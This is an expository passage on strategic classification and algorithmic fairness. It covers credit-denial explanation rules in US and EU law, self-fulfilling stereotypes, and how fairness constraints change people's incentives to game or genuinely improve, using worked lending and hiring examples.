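Lenders in the United States and the European Union can't keep their reasons entirely secret. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

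These reasons explain the decision, but they may not help the applicant become more creditworthy. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to write "length of residence" without explaining how it counted against the applicant. It also requires lenders to give the real reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even when the applicant can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan. Lenders can list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed. If an applicant fell 40 points short on bank cards and 25 on debt, the lender would list bank cards first, even if only paying off debt would make the applicant better able to repay.

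In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The ruling therefore supports a form of partial disclosure, but telling customers what would have changed the result may show them how to raise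 their score without becoming more likely to pay.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people and that those people believe harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that uses the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides this right. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for high-risk systems, so the Act's timetable may have changed.

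None of these laws requires a lender to tell people what would make them more likely to repay. A lender could do so reliably only if it knew which features affect repayment, and it generally can't learn this from its past records. Some notices will help anyway, since a borrower who learns that late payments counted against them can start paying on time. But a lender could also comply by truthfully citing "too few bank cards" as its reason, which would encourage gaming.

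## How do decision rules change how many people become qualified?

In most of the models so far, people look at a rule, compare it with their own features and decide what to change. But many qualifications take years to acquire. A teenager chooses whether to train as an engineer years before an employer sees a CV or a test score, and can't be sure what that score will be. The choice depends on how much training would raise the chance of getting a job.

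Let $w$ be the stakes and $C$ the cost of becoming qualified. A person who makes this investment gets a favourable decision with a probability equal to the true positive rate (TPR), and so expects $w\cdot\text{TPR}-C$. A person who doesn't invest may still get one, with a probability equal to the false positive rate (FPR), and expects $w\cdot\text{FPR}$. Investing is therefore worthwhile if

$$w(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})>C.$$

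If $G(c)$ is the share of a group whose cost is below $c$, the group's qualification rate is

$$\pi=G\big(w(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\big).$$

Suppose a job is worth 100 to candidates. If the employer hires 80% of qualified candidates and 10% of unqualified ones, becoming qualified is worth 70. If it relaxes its rule and hires 95% and 60% of these groups, every candidate is more likely to be hired, but becoming qualified is worth only 35. If it hires everyone or no one, becoming qualified is worth nothing. A group's qualification rate therefore depends on how well the employer can tell its qualified members from the rest.

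### How a low opinion of a group can confirm itself

This condition comes from labour economics. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1973 that employers' prejudiced beliefs could be self-fulfilling, using a model where employers paid minorities less for the same work. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) moved the argument from pay to promotion, where discrimination is harder to detect.

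Here is an invented example of their argument. A better job is worth 100 to every worker. Becoming qualified for it costs 20 for 10% of workers, 35 for 20%, 50 for 40% and 90 for the remaining 30%. These costs are the same in two groups, B and W. Employers see only a worker's group and test score, and scores follow the same pattern in both groups:

| Score | Qualified workers | Unqualified workers |
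|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 10% |
| Middle | 40% | 20% |
| Low | 10% | 70% |

An employer gains as much from promoting a qualified worker as it loses from promoting an unqualified one. If employers believe that 70% of group W are qualified, they promote its high and middle scorers. Qualified workers then have a 90% chance of promotion and unqualified ones a 30% chance, so becoming qualified raises a worker's chance by 60 percentage points, and 70% of the group become qualified. If employers believe that only 30% of group B are qualified, they think a middle scorer from B is more likely to be unqualified than qualified, so they promote only the high scorers. Becoming qualified then raises a B worker's chance by only 40 points, and 30% become qualified. Employers' beliefs about both groups are correct, even though the groups differ only in what employers expected of them.

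Coate and Loury ask whether affirmative action, modeled as a law that makes employers promote both groups at the same rate, would break this circle. Suppose group B makes up 20% of the workforce and employers promote 72% of group W. Because B is the smaller group, employers would rather raise its rate to 72% than turn down good workers from W. So they promote all of B's high and middle scorers and almost half of its low scorers. Unqualified members of B now have a 62% chance of promotion, compared with 95% for qualified ones, so becoming qualified is worth only about 32. Workers whose cost is 35 stop investing, employers have to promote even more low scorers, and the group's qualification rate falls to 10%.

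The same law also allows a much better outcome, in which employers expect as much of B as of W and use the same standard for both, and 70% of each group qualifies. Coate and Loury find that affirmative action is certain to eliminate the stereotype in some circumstances, but that in others, which they consider equally plausible, the stereotype can persist or get worse. They expect better results from directly rewarding disadvantaged workers who advance, which increases the incentive to qualify without lowering the standard.

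Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, tested the model in a laboratory. They easily reproduced the good outcome. Where the theory predicted the bad outcome, participants invested more than expected, which Carlin, Kidd and Pot attribute to a preference for certainty. The bad outcome may therefore be less likely than the theory suggests, although participants in a laboratory face a smaller decision than whether to spend years in training.

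*Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) gives field evidence that the way employers treat a group can affect its performance. The study followed new cashiers in 34 French supermarkets. A computer program set their shifts, so they worked with different managers on different days and couldn't choose which. The researchers measured managers' bias by timing how quickly the managers linked North African names with words about incompetence. On days with more biased managers, cashiers with North African or sub-Saharan African names were absent more often, scanned items more slowly and were less likely to stay late. These effects didn't appear among other cashiers.

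On average, minority cashiers served about as many customers as their colleagues, but when their managers were unbiased they served 9% more. Glover and colleagues think the chain may have held minority applicants to a higher standard because bias lowered their average performance. If so, records of equal average performance would hide both the bias and its effect on hiring.

The study doesn't test the investment condition. The same cashiers did better on other days, so the difference came from effort, not skill. Minority cashiers most likely worked less hard because biased managers interacted with them less.

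### One cut-off for two groups

In Coate and Loury's model, equally qualified groups produce the same scores. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) studies an employer who must use one rule for two groups whose scores mean different things.

In one of their examples, scores run from 0 to 1. Qualified members of group 1 score between 0.4 and 1, and unqualified members score below 0.4. In group 2, perhaps because its members get more test coaching, the dividing line is 0.8. Scores are evenly spread within each range. The job is worth 0.6, and the cost of becoming qualified is evenly spread from 0 to 1 in both groups, so the share who invest equals what investing is worth. The groups are the same size, and a good hire gains the employer as much as a bad one loses. People respond to three possible cut-offs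 like this:

| Cut-off | TPR and FPR, group 1 | TPR and FPR, group 2 | Qualified, group 1 | Qualified, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100%, 0% | 100%, 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 0.57 | 71%, 0% | 100%, 29% | 43% | 43% |
| 0.8 | 33%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 20% | 60% |

At 0.4, unqualified members of group 2 have an even chance of being hired, so fewer of them try to qualify. At 0.8, group 1 invests less because the employer rejects most of its qualified members.

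Whether a cut-off lasts depends on what the employer gains by hiring people who score between 0.4 and 0.8. Everyone in this range is either a qualified member of group 1 or an unqualified member of group 2. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. When the cut-off is 0.4, each 0.1-wide band in the range contains 100 qualified people and about 88 unqualified ones. The employer gains by hiring them, so it keeps the cut-off at 0.4. When the cut-off is 0.8, each band contains only 33 qualified people and 50 unqualified ones, so the employer keeps rejecting them.

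When the cut-off is about 0.57, each band contains about 71 of each. The employer neither gains nor loses by hiring these people, so any cut-off from 0.4 to 0.8 is equally good for it, and it has no reason to stay at 0.57. If slightly more of group 1 qualify, 0.4 becomes the best choice, and group 2's rate falls to 30%. If slightly fewer do, 0.8 becomes the best choice, and group 1's rate falls to 20%. The balanced outcome is unstable, and in practice small measurement errors would upset it.

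Which cut-offs last also depends on how much the job is worth. Above about 0.69, only the cut-off of 0.4 would last, and below about 0.55, only 0.8 would.

One group can fall behind even if neither has a built-in advantage. Liu and colleagues also consider groups that are mirror images of each other. Suppose an employer combines two features into a score, and the weights that perfectly identify qualified people in one group are at a 45-degree angle to the weights that do so in the other. If the reward is 0.8, using one group's ideal weights gives that group a qualification rate of 80% and the other group a rate of 40%. Weights halfway between would give both groups a rate of 60%.

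If an employer gains more from a good hire than it loses from a bad one, it does best with the weights that suit the group with more qualified people, so that group stays ahead. If the loss is larger, the employer does best with the weights that suit the group with more unqualified people. That group then invests in becoming qualified and overtakes the other, the employer switches weights, and each group's qualification rate keeps alternating between 80% and 40%.

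### When separate rules and subsidies backfire

If the employer could use a different cut-off for each group, it would choose 0.4 for group 1 and 0.8 for group 2. Both groups would reach a 60% qualification rate, and the employer would make no mistakes. Liu and colleagues prove that whenever each group has its own perfect rule, separate rules leave every group at least as qualified as it would be in any lasting outcome under a shared rule.

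When scores are noisy, separate rules can keep a group's qualification rate low. In the promotion example, separate standards keep group B's rate at 30%. If employers had to apply one standard to everyone, they would consider the whole workforce, 62% of which is qualified, and promote the middle scorers. Becoming qualified would then be worth 60 to members of B as well, and the group's rate would rise to 70%.

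Liu and colleagues found both effects in simulations based on the 301,536 American credit scores that Milli and colleagues also used. In the model, people choose whether to invest in gaining the means to repay a loan. Those who invest receive a score drawn from the scores of people in their racial group who repaid, and the rest receive one drawn from the scores of those who defaulted. When the costs of investing were evenly spread, separate cut-offs raised the qualification rates of white and Asian borrowers and lowered those of black and Hispanic borrowers, by less than 3 percentage points. When costs fell into two clusters and the initial qualification rate was very low or very high, separate cut-offs left one group with far fewer qualified members than a shared rule did.

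A subsidy for investment lowers the cost of becoming qualified instead of changing the decision rule. In the promotion example, paying members of group B 15 towards their training would lower the cost for the largest set of workers from 50 to 35. They gain 40 by becoming qualified, so they would now train, and 70% of the group would qualify. Once employers noticed, they would start promoting middle scorers too. Becoming qualified would then be worth 60, which is more than the full cost of 50, so the subsidy could end and the same workers would still train. A subsidy of 5 would not lead anyone else to qualify, because it would go entirely to people who were going to train anyway.

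The subsidies for gaming that Hu and colleagues studied could leave everyone worse off, but Liu and colleagues prove that an investment subsidy always makes a higher qualification rate possible for the subsidized group. They don't prove that the group will reach it, and another group's rate may fall. In the mirror-image example, suppose investment costs in group 1 are so high that only 30% of its members would invest even under the weights that suit them. The employer then always uses the weights that suit group 2, and group 1's qualification rate is 15%. If a subsidy raises that 30% to 50%, the employer may either keep its old weights, which raises group 1's rate to 25%, or switch to the weights that suit group 1, which raises group 1's rate to 50% but lowers group 2's from 80% to 40%.

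In the credit simulations, lowering black borrowers' costs raised their qualification rate, but large subsidies reduced the rates of other groups. Very large subsidies also lowered the rate of the group that received them. With separate cut-offs, that group's rate then kept rising and falling without settling. This is probably because the lender approves nearly everyone in a group when nearly all of them are qualified, so people lose their reason to invest.

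Liu and colleagues warn against treating the simulations as policy advice. The credit records don't show what anyone invested, and a good business owner may still default in a recession. The model also assumes the lender knows how accurate its rule is for everyone, including the people it rejects.

### Refitting a rule and looking ahead

The employer in these examples never looks ahead. It fits the best rule to the people it currently sees, they respond, and it refits. Perdomo and colleagues' theory of performative prediction describes this process in general terms. Let $D(\theta)$ be the population that results when the decision-maker publishes rule $\theta$, and let $L(\theta',D(\theta))$ be the loss from applying rule $\theta'$ to that population. A rule $\theta_S$ is *performatively stable*, and a rule $\theta_O$ is *performatively optimal*, if

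$$\theta_S\in\arg\min_{\theta}L(\theta,D(\theta_S)),\qquad \theta_O\in\arg\min_{\theta}L(\theta,D(\theta)).$$

When retraining stops changing the rule, the result is a stable rule, one that is the best response to the population it has produced. The decision-maker then sees no reason to change it, even though it may be far from the optimal rule, which produces the best result once everyone has responded.

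For the employer choosing between 0.4 and 0.8, both cut-offs are stable. If each good hire counts as 1 and each bad hire as −1, the employer scores 550 at 0.4 and about 667 at 0.8. An employer that starts at 0.4 and refits every year will never discover that 0.8 is better for it. But 0.8 leaves 800 people qualified across the two groups, compared with 900 at 0.4, so looking ahead helps the employer without necessarily helping the people it judges.

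Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification in Equilibrium*, work out which rules a decision-maker would choose if it anticipated how people would respond. People in their model decide whether to comply with a standard, using the same condition as before, and the decision-maker sees a noisy signal of what they did. The best rule is always a single cut-off on that signal, but the most accurate rule sometimes rewards the people with the *worst* signals.

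In one example, the stakes are 4. Signals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for people who comply and on 0 for everyone else. Without any incentive, 16% of people would comply.

| Rule | Share who comply | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 16% | 84% |
| Accept signals above −0.26 | 91% | 85% |
| Accept signals below −1.55 | 7% | 87% |

The last rule accepts about 6% of the people who don't comply and almost nobody who does. These acceptances, nearly all of them mistakes, lead more than half of the people who would have complied not to. Rejecting almost everybody is very accurate when almost nobody complies.

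To get this result, the decision-maker has to keep a promise to reward people who almost certainly didn't comply. A decision-maker who refitted the rule for accuracy after each round would break that promise immediately, but would never settle on a rule in this example. Starting from 16%, compliance would rise to 44% and then to 98%. The decision-maker would then accept practically everyone, compliance would fall back to 16%, and the cycle would repeat.

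In their slides *Algorithmic Classification*, Penn and Patty apply the idea to two groups with different costs. Each group's most accurate rule changes compliance, raising it from 31% to 85% in the low-cost group and lowering it from 23% to 13% in the high-cost group. The rules are 81% and 80% accurate, respectively, so an auditor who compared only accuracy would find almost no difference between the groups.

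The problem comes from the decision-maker's goals. If it counts correct rejections as successes, it prefers the people it rejects to be unqualified. Penn and Patty prove that if the decision-maker meets two requirements, its best rule never pushes compliance below its natural level. First, whatever it decides about someone, it must do at least as well if that person has complied as if they haven't. Second, it must not prefer the wrong decision both for people who comply and for people who don't. A lender that profits from good loans, loses money on bad ones and gets nothing from refusals meets both requirements. It may still choose a rule that gives a group only a weak incentive to comply, as the employer does with group 1 by setting the cut-off at 0.8.

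Penn and Patty also let people cheat, which improves their signal and is easier than complying. The decision-maker may then do better with two cut-offs than with one. In one example, the most accurate single cut-off leads 35% of people to cheat. A rule that rejects only people with middling signals reduces this to 21% and raises accuracy from 61% to 62%. People gain less by cheating under this rule because it accepts those with very low signals. However, it also lowers compliance from 65% to 63%. A lender would also struggle to explain to a rejected borrower with a middling score why someone with a very low score got a loan.

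### Lending over many rounds

Loans can also change people's prospects directly, by making borrowers richer or ruining their credit. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with 24,000 people based on American census data. Borrowers who repay become richer. People are more likely to apply if their group is richer or has recently had many loans approved. The lender learns its policy by trial and error, and in the version below it accounts for how its decisions affect who applies.

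| What the lender maximises | Final wealth gap between men and women | Profit (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 1,181 | 7.4–7.5 |
| Profit, minus a penalty for unequal true positive rates | 1,087 | 7.4 |
| Profit, minus a penalty for unequal wealth | 47 | 4.9 |

The penalty for unequal true positive rates made little difference because the lender soon equalised the rates and could then pursue profit alone. But true positive rates count only people who apply. Men started out richer and ended up applying about four times as often as women, so they got more loans and pulled further ahead. The penalty for unequal wealth continued to affect lending because the wealth gap tended to reopen.

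Two other objectives based on true positive rates produced smaller average gaps than the penalty, but their results varied widely from run to run. Palit and colleagues keep each person's chance of defaulting fixed, so people in the simulation can become richer or give up applying but can't become more likely to repay.

*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, by Jabbari and Wang (2026), studies how much profit a lender must give up to bring two groups' average scores close together. In a single round, the lender may have to give up almost all its profit, even if the groups start out nearly identical. Over many rounds, the loss can become very small, because some loans raise borrowers' scores even though they lose money at first.

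Suppose a lender gains 1 when a loan is repaid and loses 4 when it isn't, and the borrower's credit score rises by 50 if they repay and falls by 100 if they don't. Lending to someone with a 70% chance of repaying loses the lender 0.5 on average but raises the borrower's score by an average of 5. If the score keeps rising, the borrower eventually becomes profitable. In a simulation of 100 rounds, a lender that approved people whose scores it expected to rise earned more in total than one that maximised its profit in every round. The gap between the groups also narrowed.

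The mathematical guarantees need stronger assumptions. One version assumes that these borrowers rarely default, and the other assumes that the lender can lend to each of them several times before their scores change. The gap must also not come mainly from people whom lending would harm. Scores in this model rise and fall with repayment, and people don't choose whether to invest in becoming qualified. If they did, a lender known for approving borrowers with mediocre prospects might give them less reason to improve those prospects first.

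## What do fairness constraints do to the incentives to game and to improve?

Decision-makers can build fairness into a classifier by requiring some measure, such as the approval rate, to be nearly equal across groups. They usually check this on past records. But people respond to the constrained classifier too, and their responses can undo the equality or leave one group with less reason to improve.

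### How the fairer rule can become the less fair one

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans. Everyone who starts with a score of 600 or more would repay, nobody else would, and raising a score doesn't change whether someone repays.

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 700 or more | 30 | 15 |
| 600–699 | 40 | 15 |
| 500–599 | 20 | 50 |
| 400–499 | 10 | 20 |

With a cut-off of 600, the lender makes no mistakes on these records, but it approves 70% of group A and only 30% of group B. The lender decides that the groups' approval rates may differ by at most 15 percentage points, and it must use one cut-off for everybody. It could raise the cut-off to 700, which would turn away 55 people who would repay. Or it could lower the cut-off to about 517, which would approve about 58 people who wouldn't repay, if scores are evenly spread within each row. If both kinds of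 mistake are equally bad, the lender raises the cut-off.

Applicants then climb up to 100 points to reach the published cut-off:

| Cut-off | Approved on original scores (A, B) | Gap | Approved after climbing (A, B) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 (ordinary) | 70%, 30% | 40 | 90%, 80% | 10 |
| 700 (constrained) | 30%, 15% | 15 | 70%, 30% | 40 |

*Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2023) calls this *fairness reversal*, because the classifier with the fairness constraint ends up less fair, by the constraint's own measure, than the one without it. Once people raise their scores, a cut-off of 700 lets in everyone who started at 600 or above, so the original gap returns. If the lender had lowered the cut-off to 517 instead, nearly everyone in both groups would get in, and the gap would shrink to about 2 points.

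Estornell and colleagues call a constrained rule *selective* if it closes the gap by rejecting more people, mostly from the advantaged group, and *inclusive* if it closes the gap by accepting more people from the disadvantaged one. They prove that a selective rule always leads to a reversal for some range of movement. Gaming only turns rejections into approvals, so if people could move far enough, everyone would be approved and the gap would vanish under either rule. The ordinary rule is more lenient, so its gap nearly closes while the gap under the selective rule is still wide. The proof covers gaps in approval rates, true positive rates and false positive rates. It also holds with many features, provided that the selective rule accepts only people whom the ordinary rule would accept.

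A constraint tends to make a rule selective when the advantaged group is overrepresented just above the ordinary cut-off. In the example, 40 of the 55 people scoring between 600 and 699 belong to group A, so rejecting everyone in that range closes much of the gap. But those people are the closest to the new cut-off, and they raise their scores enough to be accepted again.

How much weight the decision-maker gives to fairness matters as well. The learner in this study maximises

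$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{accuracy}-\alpha\times\text{gap between groups}.$$

Reversals are unlikely when $\alpha$ is large. They are most common and largest at moderate values of $\alpha$, which a decision-maker would choose if it wanted to be fairer without losing much accuracy.

Estornell and colleagues tested this on five standard datasets with simulated gaming. The table shows how the constraint changed the share of favourable predictions in three examples that use two features each, before anyone games:

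| Data (favourable prediction) | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers (high income) | Men, 63% to 42% | Women, 45% to 39% | 18 to 3 |
| Communities (low crime) | White, 84% to 62% | Non-white, 26% to 23% | 58 to 39 |
| Law students (passing the bar exam) | White, 64% to 62% | Non-white, 35% to 51% | 29 to 11 |

In the data on workers and communities, the constraint lowered the rates of both groups, and reversals followed when people gamed the rule. In the data on law students, it mostly raised the rate of the disadvantaged group, and the constrained rule stayed fairer over a broad range of gaming. Reversals were common across the study's datasets and learning methods but far from universal. An earlier version, *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (2021), found them infrequent in data on reoffending when the classifier used many features, partly because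 the most predictive features were less strongly linked to race than in the other datasets.

A reversal isn't always a reason to prefer the ordinary rule. In the lending example, the ordinary cut-off has a narrow gap because it approves 70 people who won't repay, 50 of them from group B. The constrained cut-off of 700 makes no mistakes, since it happens to be the cut-off that guards against gaming. Estornell and colleagues prove that a selective rule on a single score also becomes more accurate than the ordinary one for some range of how far people can move their scores. The reversal should therefore worry a lender that wants equal approval rates, but one that cares mainly about repayment might welcome it.

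Even when approval rates are equal, one group may have to do more to be approved. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) points out that standard fairness constraints don't necessarily narrow this gap, and proposes training classifiers to directly reduce the burden on minority groups.

### When a constraint encourages cheating

A decision-maker that may use a separate cut-off for each group can meet a fairness measure by raising one and lowering the other. Zhang, Khalili and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation*, study how this affects gaming when its results are uncertain. Their main example is paying a qualified person to sit an exam. The cheat pays a fixed cost and gets a mark drawn from the marks of qualified people, so the chance of passing rises from the false positive rate to the true positive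 rate. If passing is worth 1, an unqualified person cheats when

$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}>\text{cost}.$$

The difference between qualified and unqualified candidates' chances of passing an exam honestly determines both whether people invest in becoming qualified and how much unqualified candidates gain by cheating. An exam that sorts honest candidates well therefore gives unqualified ones more reason to cheat. This difference is small when nearly everyone passes or nearly everyone fails, and it peaks somewhere in between. A fairness constraint that moves a group's pass mark towards that peak encourages cheating.

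Suppose marks average 60 for qualified people and 50 for unqualified people in both groups, with a standard deviation of 10, and the cost of cheating is evenly spread from 0 to 1. Cheating then peaks at a pass mark of 55. A college uses a pass mark of 45 for group A, most of whom are qualified, and 60 for group B, most of whom aren't. Because qualified people get the same marks in both groups, equal opportunity requires a common pass mark:

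| Pass mark | Unqualified people in A who cheat | Unqualified people in B who cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 45 for A, 60 for B | 24% | 34% |
| 47 for both | 29% | 29% |
| 52 for both | 37% | 37% |

If group A is much larger, the college will choose a common pass mark close to the one that suits A, such as 47. This encourages cheating in A and discourages it in B, whose pass mark has moved well past the point where cheating peaks. If the groups are closer in size, the common mark might be 52, and cheating rises in both.

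Zhang and colleagues prove that when one group is large and highly qualified and the other is mostly unqualified, a fairness constraint encourages gaming in the first and discourages it in the second. A constraint can discourage gaming in both groups if both are mostly qualified or both mostly unqualified, but only with particular group sizes and score distributions. In simulations with American credit scores, constraints usually had opposite effects on the two groups, but when gaming was very costly, demographic parity encouraged it among both black and Hispanic borrowers. The researchers assumed the costs because they had no real data on them.

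Guarding against gaming without a fairness constraint can widen the gap between groups. In this model, the decision-maker discourages gaming by moving each cut-off further from the peak, lowering it for a mostly qualified group and raising it for a mostly unqualified one. With the credit scores, this increased the difference in true positive rates between white and black borrowers from 13.6 to 35.5 percentage points, measured on their scores before gaming. A lender that ignores gaming sometimes makes more money with a fairness constraint, because the constraint happens to reduce its losses from gaming.

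### Keeping the constraint half secret

In *Partial Fairness Awareness*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that fairness reversal happens because advantaged people exploit a fairness constraint when it is public. But they also argue that hiding the constraint completely leads qualified people to misjudge what they need to do and fail. As a compromise, they propose publishing a list of constraints the decision-maker might be using, such as demographic parity, predictive parity or none, without revealing which one applies. People apply repeatedly and update their beliefs about the hidden constraint after each decision.

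In simulations on three real datasets and one artificial one, this produced smaller gaps in approval rates than full publication and accepted about as many qualified people, often more after many rounds. But Lv and colleagues prove that people's beliefs converge on the true constraint despite the secrecy, as long as the constraints on the list lead to distinguishable decisions. In one test, the gap grew from 0.170 after 5 rounds to 0.188 after 40 as people learned. Few borrowers would apply for the same loan 40 times, so in practice most might never learn much.

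The proposal also gives up some transparency. If "none" is on the list, rejected applicants, including those the constraint is meant to protect, can't tell whether the lender is applying any fairness constraint, though a regulator could check in confidence. It is also doubtful that publicity about the constraint causes reversals. In Estornell and colleagues' account, people respond to the classifier, so someone who knows that the cut-off is 700 gains nothing from learning why the lender chose it. Hiding the constraint therefore helps only if it keeps people from working out the cut-off.

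### When people can improve as well as game

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* adds fairness constraints to a model in which people can game, improve or do neither. Gaming and improving each have a fixed cost and raise a person's score by an uncertain amount. Improving costs more, but it tends to raise the score more and always makes the person qualified.

A simplified version without the uncertainty shows why a constraint can discourage improvement. Suppose a disadvantaged group has 150 unqualified members, one at each score from 500 to 649. A loan is worth 1. Gaming costs 0.2 and raises a score by up to 50 points, while improvement costs 0.6 and raises it by up to 150.

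| Cut-off for this group | Pass as they are | Game | Improve | Do nothing and fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 600 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 650 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 700 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The lender starts with a cut-off of 650. It then adopts demographic parity, which requires it to approve 100 of these 150 people to match the other group's approval rate. If it ignores how people respond, it lowers the cut-off to 550, where 100 of them already pass. The other 50 game their way in, so the lender misses its target, and nobody improves. A lender that anticipates the responses can instead publish a cut-off of 700, and then exactly 100 people get in, all of whom have become able to repay.

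This holds only if improving costs less than the loan is worth. If it cost more, the lender that anticipates responses would need a cut-off of 600. It would meet its target by approving 50 people who passed without changing anything and 50 who gamed, and none of the 100 would be able to repay.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove a general result about groups whose members have the means to improve. If a constraint raises the advantaged group's cut-off and lowers the disadvantaged group's, the advantaged group improves more and the disadvantaged group improves less. Unqualified members of the disadvantaged group also game more. The result assumes that the cut-offs are in the range where raising them increases improvement (550 to 650 in the example), that score distributions are symmetrical, and that gaming works equally well for qualified and unqualified people. Differences left over from the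 past are enough to produce the effect, even if the groups now have the same costs and opportunities.

This theorem applies both to lenders that ignore responses and to lenders that anticipate them. The evidence that anticipating responses protects the incentive to improve comes from simulations with American credit scores for white and black borrowers. When the lender ignored responses, both demographic parity and equal opportunity reduced improvement among black borrowers. Under demographic parity, it lowered their cut-off so far that many passed without doing anything and others gamed. The lender that anticipated responses lowered the cut-off only slightly, because it counted the people who would improve. With or without a fairness constraint, both groups had higher qualification rates under this lender than under the one that ignored responses, and the difference was larger for black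 borrowers.

The simulations probably exaggerate what people can achieve. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh cite evidence that real improvement adds about 45 to 85 points to a credit score and gaming about 7 to 45. They scale all scores from 0 to 1 and let improvement add 0.45 to 0.85 for people who start out unqualified. American credit scores usually run from 300 to 850, so 45 to 85 points would be only about 0.08 to 0.15 on the 0-to-1 scale. With such small gains, far fewer people could improve enough to pass, and a lender might have to lower the cut-off after all.

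### Should the opportunity to improve be equal?

Instead of equalising decisions, a decision-maker could equalise how hard it is for rejected people to change them. Researchers have proposed several ways of measuring this:

- *Equal recourse*, from Gupta and colleagues in 2019, requires rejected people to need the same effort on average in every group.
- *Effort unfairness*, from Heidari and colleagues in the same year, asks whether people in different groups can gain as much from a given effort. A version for yes-or-no decisions, called *bounded effort*, compares the share of each whole group that is rejected now but could pass with a limited effort.
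- *Equal improvability*, from *Equal Improvability* (2022), compares the share of each group's *rejected* members who could pass with that limited effort.

These can disagree about the same decisions. Suppose the cut-off is 600, every point takes the same effort, and the limit is 50 points:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 20 | 40 |
| Rejected | 10 | 10 |
| Points they need | 10 for five people, 90 for the other five | 50 for everyone |
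| Average needed (equal recourse) | 50 | 50 |
| Share of whole group within reach (bounded effort) | 25% | 25% |
| Share of rejected within reach (equal improvability) | 50% | 100% |

The lender satisfies equal recourse and bounded effort but fails equal improvability, because half of group A's rejected members have no realistic way to pass. If the limit were 40 points, nobody in group B could pass, and group B would be the one at a disadvantage by the equal improvability measure.

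*Equal Improvability* simulates two groups that begin with different score distributions. In each round, the decision-maker accepts half of all applicants, and rejected people try to improve. The distributions grew more alike under equal improvability and further apart under equal recourse and under bounded effort. The researchers chose a scenario in which people far from the cut-off make little effort. Under their formula, anyone 0.8 or more below it makes none, even though one group's scores have a standard deviation of 3. This favours a measure that counts people close to the cut-off over one that averages everyone's distance from it.

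None of the three measures separates improvement from gaming unless the decision-maker counts only changes that make people more qualified. Half of group A's rejected members need just 10 points to be accepted, and in the model of Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, people this close to acceptance often game. Equal distances in points are also a poor guide to equal effort when each point is harder for one group to gain.

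*Setting Fair Incentives to Maximize Improvement* studies how much people improve, assuming that they aim for the nearest target above them and give up if they can't reach it. Suppose everyone in group A has a mark of 50, everyone in group B has 41, and each person can gain up to 10. The best target for A alone is 60, and for B alone it is 51. If a school sets both, group A aims only for 51 and gains 1 mark. With targets of 50 and 60 instead, A gains 10 and B gains 9. When everyone has the same limit on how far they can improve, there is always a set of targets that brings every group reasonably close to its best possible total improvement. When limits differ, such a set may not exist.

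Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025), in *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*, compare the effort that a rule encourages. An outside body, such as a regulator, decides which features are desirable to improve and how to measure the difference in desirable effort between groups. The decision-maker then chooses the best rule for its own purposes that keeps this difference below a tolerance $\beta$. If $\hat w_g$ is what group $g$ believes the weights to be, $C$ describes how effort on one feature affects others, and $A_g$ contains the group's costs, its members maximise $\hat w_g^{\top}Ce-\tfrac12e^{\top}A_ge$. Their effort is therefore

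$$e_g=A_g^{-1}C^{\top}\hat w_g.$$

The two groups can respond differently to the same rule because one finds it harder to respond or because they have learned different things about the rule. The researchers bound how much accuracy or welfare the decision-maker loses for a given tolerance. In their experiments with census data, the constraint caused the largest loss when the groups differed most on the desirable features. A regulator might want to require only that the disadvantaged group has at least as much incentive as the other. Finding the best rule under this one-sided requirement is computationally intractable, so the researchers give an approximation.

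A strict tolerance can reduce desirable effort in every group. Suppose studying is the only feature, everyone knows its weight, and $A_g$ is 1 for one group and 2 for the other. At a weight of 1, the groups' efforts are 1 and 0.5. If the tolerance is 0.25, the decision-maker has to halve the weight, and the efforts fall to 0.5 and 0.25. With a tolerance of zero, it couldn't reward studying at all. Lowering $A_g$ to 1 for the second group, for example with free tuition, would close the gap at a weight of 1 by raising that group's effort to 1.

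## Can changed behaviour remove the conflict between fairness measures?

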